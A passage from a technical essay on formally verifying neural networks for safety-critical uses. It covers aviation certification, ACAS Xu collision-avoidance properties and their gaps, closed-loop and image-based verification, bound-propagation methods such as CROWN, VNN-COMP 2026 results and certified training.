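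Robustness concerns abnormal inputs, such as those near the boundary of the operational design domain. Monotonicity concerns the direction in which an output changes as an input changes. For example, an estimate of remaining life should not increase as evidence of wear grows.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe in more detail a verification method for this kind of estimator, a deep convolutional network. They wanted stability and monotonicity to hold everywhere, but existing tools couldn't check such global properties efficiently. So they replaced each global property with local ones, each covering the area around one test point, and encoded these as linear constraints for an existing verification tool.

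Kirov and colleagues combine abstract interpretation, which calculates a set containing every output the network could produce, with a falsifier that searches for counterexamples by simulation. The result is inconclusive when the set is too loose and the search finds nothing. They describe the combination as increasing the completeness of the analysis, but it is a complete verifier only if the sets are exact.

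The move from global to local properties is a more serious weakness. Suppose each local property allows every input to vary by 5% of its range in either direction. With five inputs, each box covers 0.1^5, or one hundred-thousandth, of the input region, so 10,000 test points would cover at most 10% of it. With 20 inputs, they would cover almost none of it. These figures exaggerate the problem because real sensor readings occupy only a small part of the region, but working out by how much would require further analysis. Kirov and colleagues leave empirical evidence for the reduction and mathematical bounds on its error to future work.

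The proofs were meant to serve EASA's learning assurance objectives. EASA specifically names the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data lead to similar models. A verifier cannot establish this because it analyses one finished network, but it can provide direct evidence about the trained model's stability.

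EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. It didn't recommend any specific tool. Collins had a commercial interest in a favourable result, since Cofer lists positioning the company as a leader in the field among the project's goals. The admission that the tools don't yet scale is therefore more persuasive than the general endorsement.

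### The gap between where proof helps and where networks are allowed

Certification alone is a weak reason to run complete verification today, except perhaps at level C, where the requirements are still unsettled. A proof is most valuable when a rare failure could be catastrophic, which in aviation means level A, but EASA doesn't yet accept networks at levels A and B, and the joint standard won't cover those levels. At level D, the FAA has accepted a network on the basis of test results.

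In 2023 Cofer proposed allowing simple networks up to level A if they had a small number of sensor inputs with defined limits, which would exclude images. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour, but could do so by formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data. For a network with very few inputs, dense testing might take less computation than formal proof, particularly if the system rounds its inputs to a grid and a program can check every point.

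Developers have the least need for the networks that would fit Cofer's proposal. He points out that ACAS Xu has alternatives that don't use machine learning, whereas machine learning is especially good at perception. Vision networks are much larger and their requirements are hard to write, so he doesn't expect complex networks to meet these objectives yet.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) gives NASA's advice to the FAA and lists formal methods as a useful form of evidence. But it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. A developer has to settle this with the certification authority, preferably before starting a long verification run. The agreement should specify the property and the input region, the objective that the proof would satisfy, the tests it would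 replace, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. If the authority would want the same tests anyway, the developer needs another reason to attempt the proof.

Complete verification can find faults that a developer would want to know about, whether or not a certification objective required the analysis. Cofer reports that Collins used the verifier Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

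### Other sectors

Other industries don't generally require proof either. The closest thing to a dedicated standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers stability, sensitivity, relevance (how much each input contributes to the output) and reachability (which states a system can get into). Using the standard is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

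IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, goes further than DO-178C in recommending formal proof. The strength of the recommendation depends on the software's safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. The 2010 edition recommends formal proof at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4, where a developer who leaves it out has to justify the decision. But the standard was written for conventional software, and a proof of one property of a network is much weaker than a proof that a program meets its full specification. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a project to adapt functional safety to AI systems, would not by itself oblige developers to prove anything, because it is a technical specification.

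For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for developers to build a safety argument from evidence gathered throughout an AI system's life. Proof can be part of that argument, but developers can also rely on testing, monitoring and the design of the surrounding system.

The EU AI Act applies across industries. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so proof is allowed but not required. The duty will take effect later than planned, on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products under sectoral legislation, according to *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026). In aviation, the Act works through EASA's own rules, so the final versions of EASA's two proposals will determine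 the form of the robustness duty for aircraft developers.

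## Writing the property and modelling the environment

Someone has to translate a requirement written in words into inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs before a developer and an authority can agree on what a proof is worth. Katz and colleagues did this for ACAS Xu, and researchers still use their ten properties. Ladner and colleagues list them as 186 problems in the 2026 competition, because the first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each.

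Even an exact proof of such a property can mislead. The property may be wrong, or an important one may be missing. The input region may omit situations that occur in service, and sensors may err by more than the developer assumed. If the proof also covers how the aircraft moves, the model of that motion may be inaccurate.

### From a sentence to inequalities

In the public ACAS Xu networks, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score, the reverse of the original table. Two of the ten properties look like this:

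| | Property 3 | Property 5 |
|---|---|---|
| In words | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" is not the best advisory | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, "strong right" is the best advisory |
| Distance (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 250 to 400 |
| Bearing of the intruder (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Heading of the intruder relative to own heading (radians) | 3.10 to π | −π to −π + 0.005 |
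| Own speed (feet per second) | 980 to 1,200 | 100 to 400 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | 960 to 1,200 | 0 to 400 |
| Required output | At least one turn scores lower than "clear of conflict" | "Strong right" scores lower than the other four |

To describe a counterexample, the developer negates the condition on the output. A counterexample to property 3 must satisfy four inequalities, because the score for "clear of conflict" has to be no higher than the score for each of the four turns. For property 5, any one of four inequalities is enough, because the property fails if a single other advisory scores as low as "strong right". A verifier can check these four possibilities one at a time.

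Some requirements compare two inputs, such as the requirement that moving the intruder farther away should never make a turn more urgent. To check this, the verifier needs two copies of the network, one for each position of the intruder. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and the input region is usually large. Katz and colleagues tried a two-copy robustness property and could prove it only on small networks. The competition's old file format could not express two-copy properties, but Ladner and colleagues report that a new version released in 2026 can.

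### What the ten properties leave open

Katz and colleagues proved both properties in the table on every network they tested, but neither property can prevent a collision. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Property 5 applies to a network for aircraft at the same altitude and covers distances only up to 400 feet, where any distance under 500 feet already counts as a near mid-air collision.

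Katz and colleagues wanted to check that the networks gave consistent advice and no unnecessary alerts, so this isn't a mistake on their part. But a reader who sees a proof that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead could easily take it for a safety guarantee.

The ten properties also leave most encounters unconstrained. For 40 of the 45 networks, only the first four apply. Properties 3 and 4 stop at 1,800 feet, and properties 1 and 2 start at about 55,900 feet, so no property limits the advisory between those distances, which make up 89% of the system's range. Even beyond 55,900 feet, properties 1 and 2 only restrict the score of "clear of conflict" and don't require the system to issue it.

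The limits of a region can exclude cases unintentionally. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder flying almost straight at the aircraft may have a relative heading just below π or just above −π. Property 3 covers only the headings just below π. Property 4 concerns an intruder ahead that is flying away more slowly than the aircraft, and it fixes the relative heading at exactly zero, so an intruder a hundredth of a degree off is outside the region.

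Property 2 raises a different problem because it may be too strict. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues tested it on the 36 networks that apply after a turn advisory, and 35 failed. They later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. However, *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports that the verifier nnenum found violations on 43 of all 45 networks. Since Katz and colleagues had proved the property on one of their 36, at least eight of the nine networks they left out must also fail. Those nine apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", so a preference for repeating it cannot explain their failures, and someone still has to decide whether the networks or the property is at fault.

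### Working backwards from a collision

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning each concerns a single evaluation of a network. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a closed loop in which the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns for a second, the inputs change, and the cycle repeats. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that this loop never leads to a near mid-air collision.

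The modelling assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the aircraft also keeps a constant speed, its sensors are perfect, and it follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A proof under these assumptions would be weak evidence of safety in real flight, where intruders manoeuvre and pilots react late. A collision under them is much more informative, because the system has failed in easy conditions.

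Like Christensen and colleagues, Bak and Tran rounded the network's inputs to a grid. Their inputs were positions, headings and speeds, and one run of the network gives the advisory for a whole grid cell. With a fixed turn rate, the motion over one second is a linear function of the positions and velocities, so a program can also calculate exactly which earlier states lead to a given set of states.

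The search starts from every possible near-collision, divided into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, the program goes back one second and finds all the states from which the assumed advisory would have led there. It runs the networks on the grid cells that contain those states and keeps only the cells where the network gives that advisory. It then goes back another second from the cells it kept. If no cells remain, the piece is safe. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replay the encounter without rounding. If the original system avoids the near-collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

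The first attempt covered all speeds and usually found a real failure in under a minute on a 128-processor server. In one encounter, the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear, and the distance between them fell to 309 feet.

In another encounter, the intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the aircraft flew at 114. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart, according to the starting positions and speeds in the published trace. Instead, the system ordered a series of right turns that brought the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and they came within 254 feet of each other. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce the total number of collisions in simulation and still cause some that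 would not have happened without it.

A third encounter, with an intruder at only 390 feet per second, probably exposed a fault in how the system represents angles. As the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, its bearing jumped from −π to π, although its real position hardly changed. The advisory switched from weak left to strong right, and a near-collision followed. None of the ten properties requires the network to produce the same output at −π and π. A developer could state this requirement as a two-copy property, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

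Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and proved that the rounded system was safe. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only near the speed of sound, and it does not apply to the original networks, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to include the rounding in the deployed system. Bak and Tran found another failure in the original system at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, but the final distance was 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot limit.

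The encounters at equal altitude used only five of the networks. Katz and colleagues had correctly proved properties 3 and 4 on all five, but the system still flies into other aircraft.

Discovering this does not require a complete network verifier. The backward search only runs the networks, and random simulation also finds failures. In 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitudes differed, simulation found only about one failure in 21 million encounters. It also missed the failures at high speed. In 150 million encounters at equal altitude, the fastest own aircraft in a near-collision was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882.

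### Choosing a model of the motion

Closed-loop verification has its own annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools applied to 12 benchmarks. The tools usually work forwards, calculating a set that contains every state the system could reach and checking that it contains no unsafe states. The set also contains states the system cannot reach, so finding an unsafe state in it may be a false alarm.

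The benchmarks show how much of the environment a developer has to specify. In one, a car follows another that suddenly slows down, and the tool has to prove that the cars stay a safe distance apart for five seconds. The lead car brakes in one prescribed way, and the starting speeds of both cars vary by less than 1%. A proof does not cover harder braking, and the benchmark's equations may not describe a real car on a wet road.

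A developer can make the model rely less on one assumption by allowing a range of behaviour. In a benchmark based on a vertical collision-avoidance system, a pilot who has been told "clear of conflict" may accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither, and a proof has to cover every choice. This is more realistic than Bak and Tran's model, which assumes exact obedience, but the tool has to check more cases.

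Tools can also change the model. Most of the controllers in the competition update their output at fixed intervals and hold it constant in between. The tool immrax supports only controllers that respond continuously, so its results concern a slightly different system. The difference may be harmless when updates are frequent, but the developer needs a separate argument for that, beyond the proof.

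### Letting a network stand in for the camera

A range of distances or speeds is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to write down every image that looks like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) says there is no established way to model the range of images a system might receive. Developers can allow each pixel to vary a little, which covers noise but misses changes such as new lighting or skid marks.

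They can also describe how the camera moves, although the regions that verifiers handle may be tiny. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark about indoor robots in which the camera can move by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A real robot is unlikely to know its position that accurately.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Guy Katz who led the Reluplex work.) Each image is 8 by 16 pixels, so the controller has 128 inputs. The team trained a second network, a generator, to produce such images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two variables that represent other differences between images, such as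 how much of a painted dash is visible. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input makes a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can verify.

They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose for any image the generator might produce. They used simple equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. The analysis guaranteed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from most starting positions, provided its heading error was reasonably small. If it started anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it would be near the centre within 16 seconds. The analysis was inconclusive for some cells near the edge.

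These guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. It was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. These images did not include other weather or times of day, which Katz, Corso and colleagues leave to future work. They also excluded the outer ranges of the two extra variables, where the generator often produced flawed images.

To measure the generator's coverage, they found the closest image it could produce to each training image. This revealed a serious problem with another generator they had trained, which seemed to produce only views between the painted dashes. A proof using that generator might have been easier to obtain, because it would never have tested the controller on a view of a dash. But a good score on this measure only means that the generator covers its training images, so it will not reveal whether the simulator leaves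 out something that a real camera would record.

### How much sensor error a proof can absorb

For ordinary sensors, a developer can often calculate whether a proof survives measurement error. Let g(x) be the amount by which the network satisfies the property at input x. For property 3, this is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest score for a turn. Suppose a verifier has proved that g(x) is at least m throughout the input region. The real situation x is in the region, but the network receives a measurement x′ that may be up to d away from x and outside the region. If g changes by at most L per unit of input, then:

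g(x′) ≥ g(x) − L·d ≥ m − L·d

The property therefore still holds for the measured input if L·d is less than m.

Suppose the proven margin is 12 points and g changes by at most 0.05 points per foot of distance. A distance error of 100 feet can reduce the margin by 5 points, to 7. The guarantee would hold for any distance error below 240 feet. When several inputs have errors, the losses add up. If g also changes by at most 200 points per radian of bearing, a bearing error of 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) can reduce the margin by another 8 points. The total possible loss of 13 points exceeds the margin, so the guarantee no longer holds, although it would have held with either error alone.

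L has to be a proven limit, not an estimate from sampled points, and it has to hold everywhere the measurement might fall. A proven limit may be loose. In the two-unit network from the first section, the output changes by at most 1 per unit of input, so the margin of 0.1 below the output limit of 0.6 tolerates any error below 0.1. Adding up the sizes of the weights gives a value for L that is easier to compute, but that value is 3, which reduces the tolerable error to 0.033. Developers who know d in advance can avoid this loss by enlarging the input region by d and verifying the property there.

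### Whether to improve the proof or the model

The same small network illustrates when an exact bound is useful. Its true maximum output is 0.5, and the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75. Suppose that the output must stay at or below 1, and that errors in the model of the environment could raise it by up to e. The relaxation is sufficient if e is at most 0.25, and the exact bound is sufficient if e is at most 0.5. Complete verification therefore changes the decision only if the developer can show that e is at most 0.5 but cannot show that it is at most 0.25.

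If the developer knows only that e could be as large as 0.6, neither bound is good enough. Better sensor data or a better model of the motion would then help more than a more precise analysis of the network. As a rule of thumb, exact verification adds little when the environment error is larger than the slack in a bound that is quick to compute. This applies especially to cameras, where usually nobody has a reliable figure for e.

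Exact answers can expose bad properties early, before anyone has modelled the environment well. The counterexamples to property 2 made Katz and colleagues reconsider the property, and a counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already revealed. An inconclusive relaxation would not have produced these counterexamples, but a falsifier can often find counterexamples too. The one in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* found violations of property 2 on all 43 networks where nnenum had found them, and both tools found three networks that violated properties 3 and 4. It makes sense to run a falsifier on a new property first, and save the complete verifier for properties for which the falsifier finds no counterexample.

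Counterexamples also only reveal properties that are too strict. If a property is too weak, as property 3 would be for preventing collisions, the verifier proves it. To catch that mistake, someone has to work out what would happen to the aircraft if the property were true.

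## Trying cheap sound bounds first

If a falsifier finds no counterexample to a property, a developer can try to prove the property with an incomplete verifier. This takes far less computation than a complete search and often works. The success rate depends mainly on the width of the input region and how the developer trained the network.

### From intervals to optimised lines

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, layer by layer. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it combines the upper limits of units with positive weights and the lower limits of units with negative weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. Calculating these limits takes about as much compute as running the network twice. But the method ignores that units share inputs, so it gave a bound of 1 for the two-unit network from the first section, whose true maximum is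 0.5.

Linear bound propagation, as in the method CROWN, keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. To find an upper bound on an output, it works as follows:

1. Find limits l and h on the input s of every ReLU.
2. For each unstable ReLU, draw one line above its graph and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is α·s, for some slope α between 0 and 1.
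3. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Replace each unit by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
4. Repeat this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. Its maximum over the box is easy to find, because each input goes to one of its two limits.

In the small network, f = u − 2v, where u = ReLU(x), v = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x lies between −1 and 1. The upper line for u is (x + 1)/2 and the lower line for v is α(x − 0.5), so:

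f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

CROWN sets α to 1 if h is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. For v, l is −1.5 and h is 0.5, so α is 0 and the bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic. The optimised form, α-CROWN, adjusts α by gradient steps. At α = 0.25 the x term disappears and the bound is 0.75. The bound is 1 − α for smaller α and 3α for larger α, so 0.75 is the best this method can do. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so the optimiser can stop at any point without invalidating the proof.

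The first step takes most of the computation, because each hidden unit needs its own backward pass to find its limits. For a public ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden units, CROWN needs about as many multiplications as 200 evaluations of the network. Each gradient step in α-CROWN repeats this calculation and takes roughly three times as much computation, so 20 steps are equivalent to about 12,000 evaluations, or 0.6 seconds at 50 microseconds each. The equivalent number of evaluations grows with the number of hidden units, so large image networks need a graphics processor.

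### The limit on single-neuron relaxations

Choosing better lines can tighten these bounds only up to a limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that for ReLU networks, no method that relaxes each activation function separately can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the full triangle for every unit. Nearly all the fast verifiers of the time used such methods. In the small network, the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.75, so no choice of slopes can prove that f stays below 0.6.

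To see whether the limit mattered in practice, they solved that linear program for networks that classify handwritten digits. The computation took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each method proved local robustness, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Fast linear bounds | Best single-neuron relaxation | MILP solver, one-hour limit | Most that could be robust |
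|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 65 | 74 | 87 | 90 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24 | 34 | 51 | 80 |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 29 | 38 | 66 | 84 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 82 | 83 | 86 | 86 |

In the first three rows, the best possible relaxation gained about 10 percentage points over fast linear bounds, and the MILP solver gained another 13 to 27. The solver timed out on some images, so the true gap may be larger. These networks are small and the experiment is old, but the theorem still applies to any method that relaxes one activation at a time.

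Later methods get past the limit by using relationships between units that the triangles leave out. In the small network, v ≥ u − 0.5 for every real x. With this constraint, if u is at most 0.5, then f is at most 0.5, because v cannot be negative. If u is larger, f is at most u − 2(u − 0.5) = 1 − u, which is below 0.5. This single constraint therefore recovers the true maximum and proves the limit of 0.6 without splitting. Useful constraints are hard to find, since 300 units form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples.

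*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU separately, but as a function of all the units that feed it instead of only their weighted sum. Its fast propagation algorithm proved more than the strongest algorithm subject to the original limit. In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) report that their incomplete verifier had a higher success rate than PRIMA, which uses multi-neuron constraints, and took 45% less time. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values without excluding any possible ones. It uses them alongside case splitting, and the competition results don't show how much the cuts contribute on their own.

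### What the competition's simplest entry could prove

VNN-COMP 2026 is the best recent source for comparing these bounds with complete tools. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, and an extended track had another 245. Each instance is a network, a property and a time limit. In the main track, the average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to 20 minutes for an image network with 138 million parameters. The organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, letting each team choose between machines with a graphics processor and one with 64 virtual processors.

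The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark, with no bonus for speed, and rescale the totals so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 instances about control certificates therefore counts as much as one with 1,080 about sentences, so the number of proofs on each benchmark is more informative than the overall ranking.

One entry, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN. If none of these settles the property, it stops without splitting the problem into cases. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, wanted to show what someone without specialist knowledge or much computing power could achieve. SuperSimple came ninth in the main track, with 544 proofs against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

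The table covers eight benchmarks from the results of Ladner and colleagues. No tool proved more than α,β-CROWN on any of them.

| Benchmark | Free inputs | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | about 4,000 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 21 | 25 |
| Distribution shift (sheared digits) | 792 | 53 | 64 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 30 | 161 | 418 |
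| ACAS Xu | 5 | 54 | 139 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 14 | 59 |
| cersyve (control certificates) | 2 to 6 | 0 | 6 |
| nn4sys (database and video-streaming networks) | 1 to 308 | 26 | 194 |

The simple tool found 83% to 99% of the proofs on the first three benchmarks and at most 39% on the others. The CORA figures come from only 25 proofs, because most of the benchmark's 180 instances had counterexamples.

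### How much of the gap is due to splitting

Some benchmarks would make incomplete methods look worse than they are. The creators of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmark removed every image that plain CROWN could prove, as they also did for a set of vision transformers. SuperSimple proved nothing on the remaining images, while α,β-CROWN found 127 proofs for CIFAR-100 and 139 for TinyImageNet. Another benchmark, of networks from certified training, has 60 instances, 36 of which the creators chose because α,β-CROWN had needed more than 100 seconds or had timed out. The creators of a third benchmark deliberately made stable units unstable. The competition report's descriptions of the benchmarks in the table mention no such filtering, but the report doesn't yet describe MalBeWare.

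A zero can also result from the tool's own limitations. SuperSimple has no result for the Collins Aerospace networks that estimate remaining useful life, although eight other tools proved all 45 properties that hold for them. The report leaves out tools that timed out on every instance of a benchmark. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which matters when an image network has millions of parameters and the time limit is 100 seconds.

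Even on the eight benchmarks in the table, the gap reflects more than the benefit of splitting. α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor and also uses cutting planes and, for small networks, mixed-integer programming. Other tools' results help separate these effects. On ACAS Xu, nine tools that refine their bounds in different ways proved between 130 and 139 properties, and on LinearizeNN, eight tools proved all 59, so SuperSimple's incomplete bounds probably held it back on those two benchmarks. On nn4sys, however, the complete tool nnenum proved only 22 properties, fewer than SuperSimple, so much of the gap there must come from other differences, such as which network operations a tool handles well.

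### Why wide regions are harder

The triangle relaxation makes its largest error at s = 0, where the real output of the ReLU is zero but the relaxation allows any value up to:

−l·h/(h − l)

This error is 0.5 if s ranges from −1 to 1, but only 0.05 if s ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. A narrower region also leaves fewer units unstable, and a stable unit causes no error. Errors in one layer widen the limits in the next, so a wide region causes especially large errors in a deep network. In the experiment by Salman and colleagues, the share of images that fast bounds could verify fell from 65% to 24% when the allowed change per pixel increased from 0.02 to 0.03.

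Developers tend to check broader properties on networks with few inputs, and it is this breadth, rather than the number of inputs itself, that loosens the bounds. For an image, local robustness usually covers tiny changes to each pixel, whereas the first ACAS Xu property covers almost every direction from which a distant intruder could approach, and the cersyve properties cover a control system's whole range of states. LinearizeNN uses the taxiing controller and image generator that Katz, Corso and colleagues joined together. Its property requires the steering output to stay within a narrow band around a linear formula, which leaves little room for error in the bound.

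Splitting the input region is also most effective when there are few inputs. Halving each side of a five-dimensional box gives 32 smaller boxes with much tighter bounds. Doing the same for an image with 3,072 inputs gives 2^3072 boxes, so verifiers split on unstable units instead. A small controller with a wide operating range is therefore a good candidate for complete verification, because simple bounds often fail on it and splitting is manageable.

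### Training a network to be easy to verify

Certified training changes the network so that simple bounds become tight. For each training example, it computes a bound on the worst output in a small region around the example and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. This tends to produce a network with fewer unstable units and smaller errors. In the experiment by Salman and colleagues, the certified network was the only one on which fast bounds came close to the exact answer. They verified 82% of images, out of a possible 86%.

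Recent results show the same effect with even simpler bounds. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks' classifications stayed the same when a few pixels changed arbitrarily. On an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, interval arithmetic proved 13% of the properties and DeepZ, a tighter method, proved 54%. On a network with certified training against altered patches, interval arithmetic proved 99% and DeepZ 98%. But each figure comes from only ten images, and the networks also differed in size.

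Interval arithmetic can give tighter bounds than DeepZ here because DeepZ makes its lower line parallel to its upper one, which allows negative ReLU outputs. In the small network, DeepZ's lower line for v reaches −0.375 at x = −1, while interval arithmetic keeps v at or above zero.

Certified training also has to suit the property to be verified. Das and colleagues left out networks trained with two other certified methods because their verifiers proved much less about few-pixel changes for those networks. A developer should therefore choose the property before training.

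The main drawback is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six recent networks, including these four. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classified correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust within 1,000 seconds.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
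| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The best ordinary classifiers exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although they are usually much larger. Requiring robustness to changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers accuracy by another 26 percentage points. A classifier that is wrong on over 40% of unaltered images would be suitable for few applications, even with robustness proofs on 35% of images.

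The wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. It isn't necessarily less robust, because α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of test images for the wide network and 6.6% for the standard one. If all those images were verified as robust, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. Recent training methods give up some ease of verification to regain accuracy, so certified training no longer guarantees that simple bounds will be enough.

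For a controller with a few inputs, trying the bounds on the ordinary network is a sensible first step. If they prove the required properties, certified training would needlessly risk lowering accuracy. A complete verifier may still prove the properties when the bounds fail, without changing the network. Certified training is more attractive for image networks, where a complete verifier might not finish, but developers should check whether the retrained network's ordinary accuracy meets the application's needs.

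### Stopping at the first proof

An incomplete verifier's proof is as good as a complete verifier's, because both are sound. Running the complete verifier afterwards would not make the result any more certain. (Either kind of tool can have bugs or rounding errors, which need separate checks.)

The developer can therefore run several methods from fastest to slowest and stop at the first proof. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma et al., 2026) tested this on a digit classifier, using a fast linear-programming method and a semidefinite one, which usually gives tighter bounds but needs much more computation. The fast method proved 14% of the images robust. The semidefinite method alone proved 22% in 156 minutes. Running the fast method first, and the semidefinite one only on images where it failed, proved 36% in 72 minutes. In theory the semidefinite method should have found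 all of these proofs alone, but its solver failed to converge on some images, including ones the fast method proved robust.

Trying a fast method first saves time on average if the fraction of instances it proves is larger than its runtime divided by the complete verifier's. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, or 29%. If it took one second per instance and a complete verifier took ten, running it first would reduce the average from 10 seconds to about 8.1. The saving may be smaller in practice because complete verifiers often start with the same bounds. But if the simple tool proves every property, the developer doesn't have to set up a complete verifier or justify it to an authority.

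A bound that fails to prove a property is not evidence that the property is false, and its value may still be good enough for the application. The developer should check whether the limit or the input region is stricter than the application requires. If neither is, and a violation would be serious, the developer should run a complete verifier on the unproven properties.

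## Running a complete verifier within a budget

If fast bounds cannot prove some properties, a developer can run a complete verifier on them, but has to decide what the verifier should split and how long it should run. The whole job may now take a few hours for a small controller, but it can take hundreds of machine-hours for image classifiers and still leave some properties unsettled.

### What to split

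Splitting the input region usually makes sense when only a few inputs can vary. Halving each of five inputs four times gives 2^20 (about a million) boxes, each one-sixteenth as wide as the original in every direction. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, so a million boxes would take about 100 batches at most. It normally needs far fewer because it stops splitting a box once it has proved the property there.

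Halving every input once gives 1,024 boxes for ten inputs, but about a billion for 30. An image has far too many inputs for this, and halving a few of them barely tightens the bounds. Splitting on an unstable ReLU removes that unit's relaxation error however many inputs the network has. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a tool called PyRAT that splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, and another called CORA that splits both at once.

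The effective input dimension matters more than the size of the input layer. For example, a verifier can split on the four inputs of the image generator joined to the taxiing controller, instead of on the 128 pixels.

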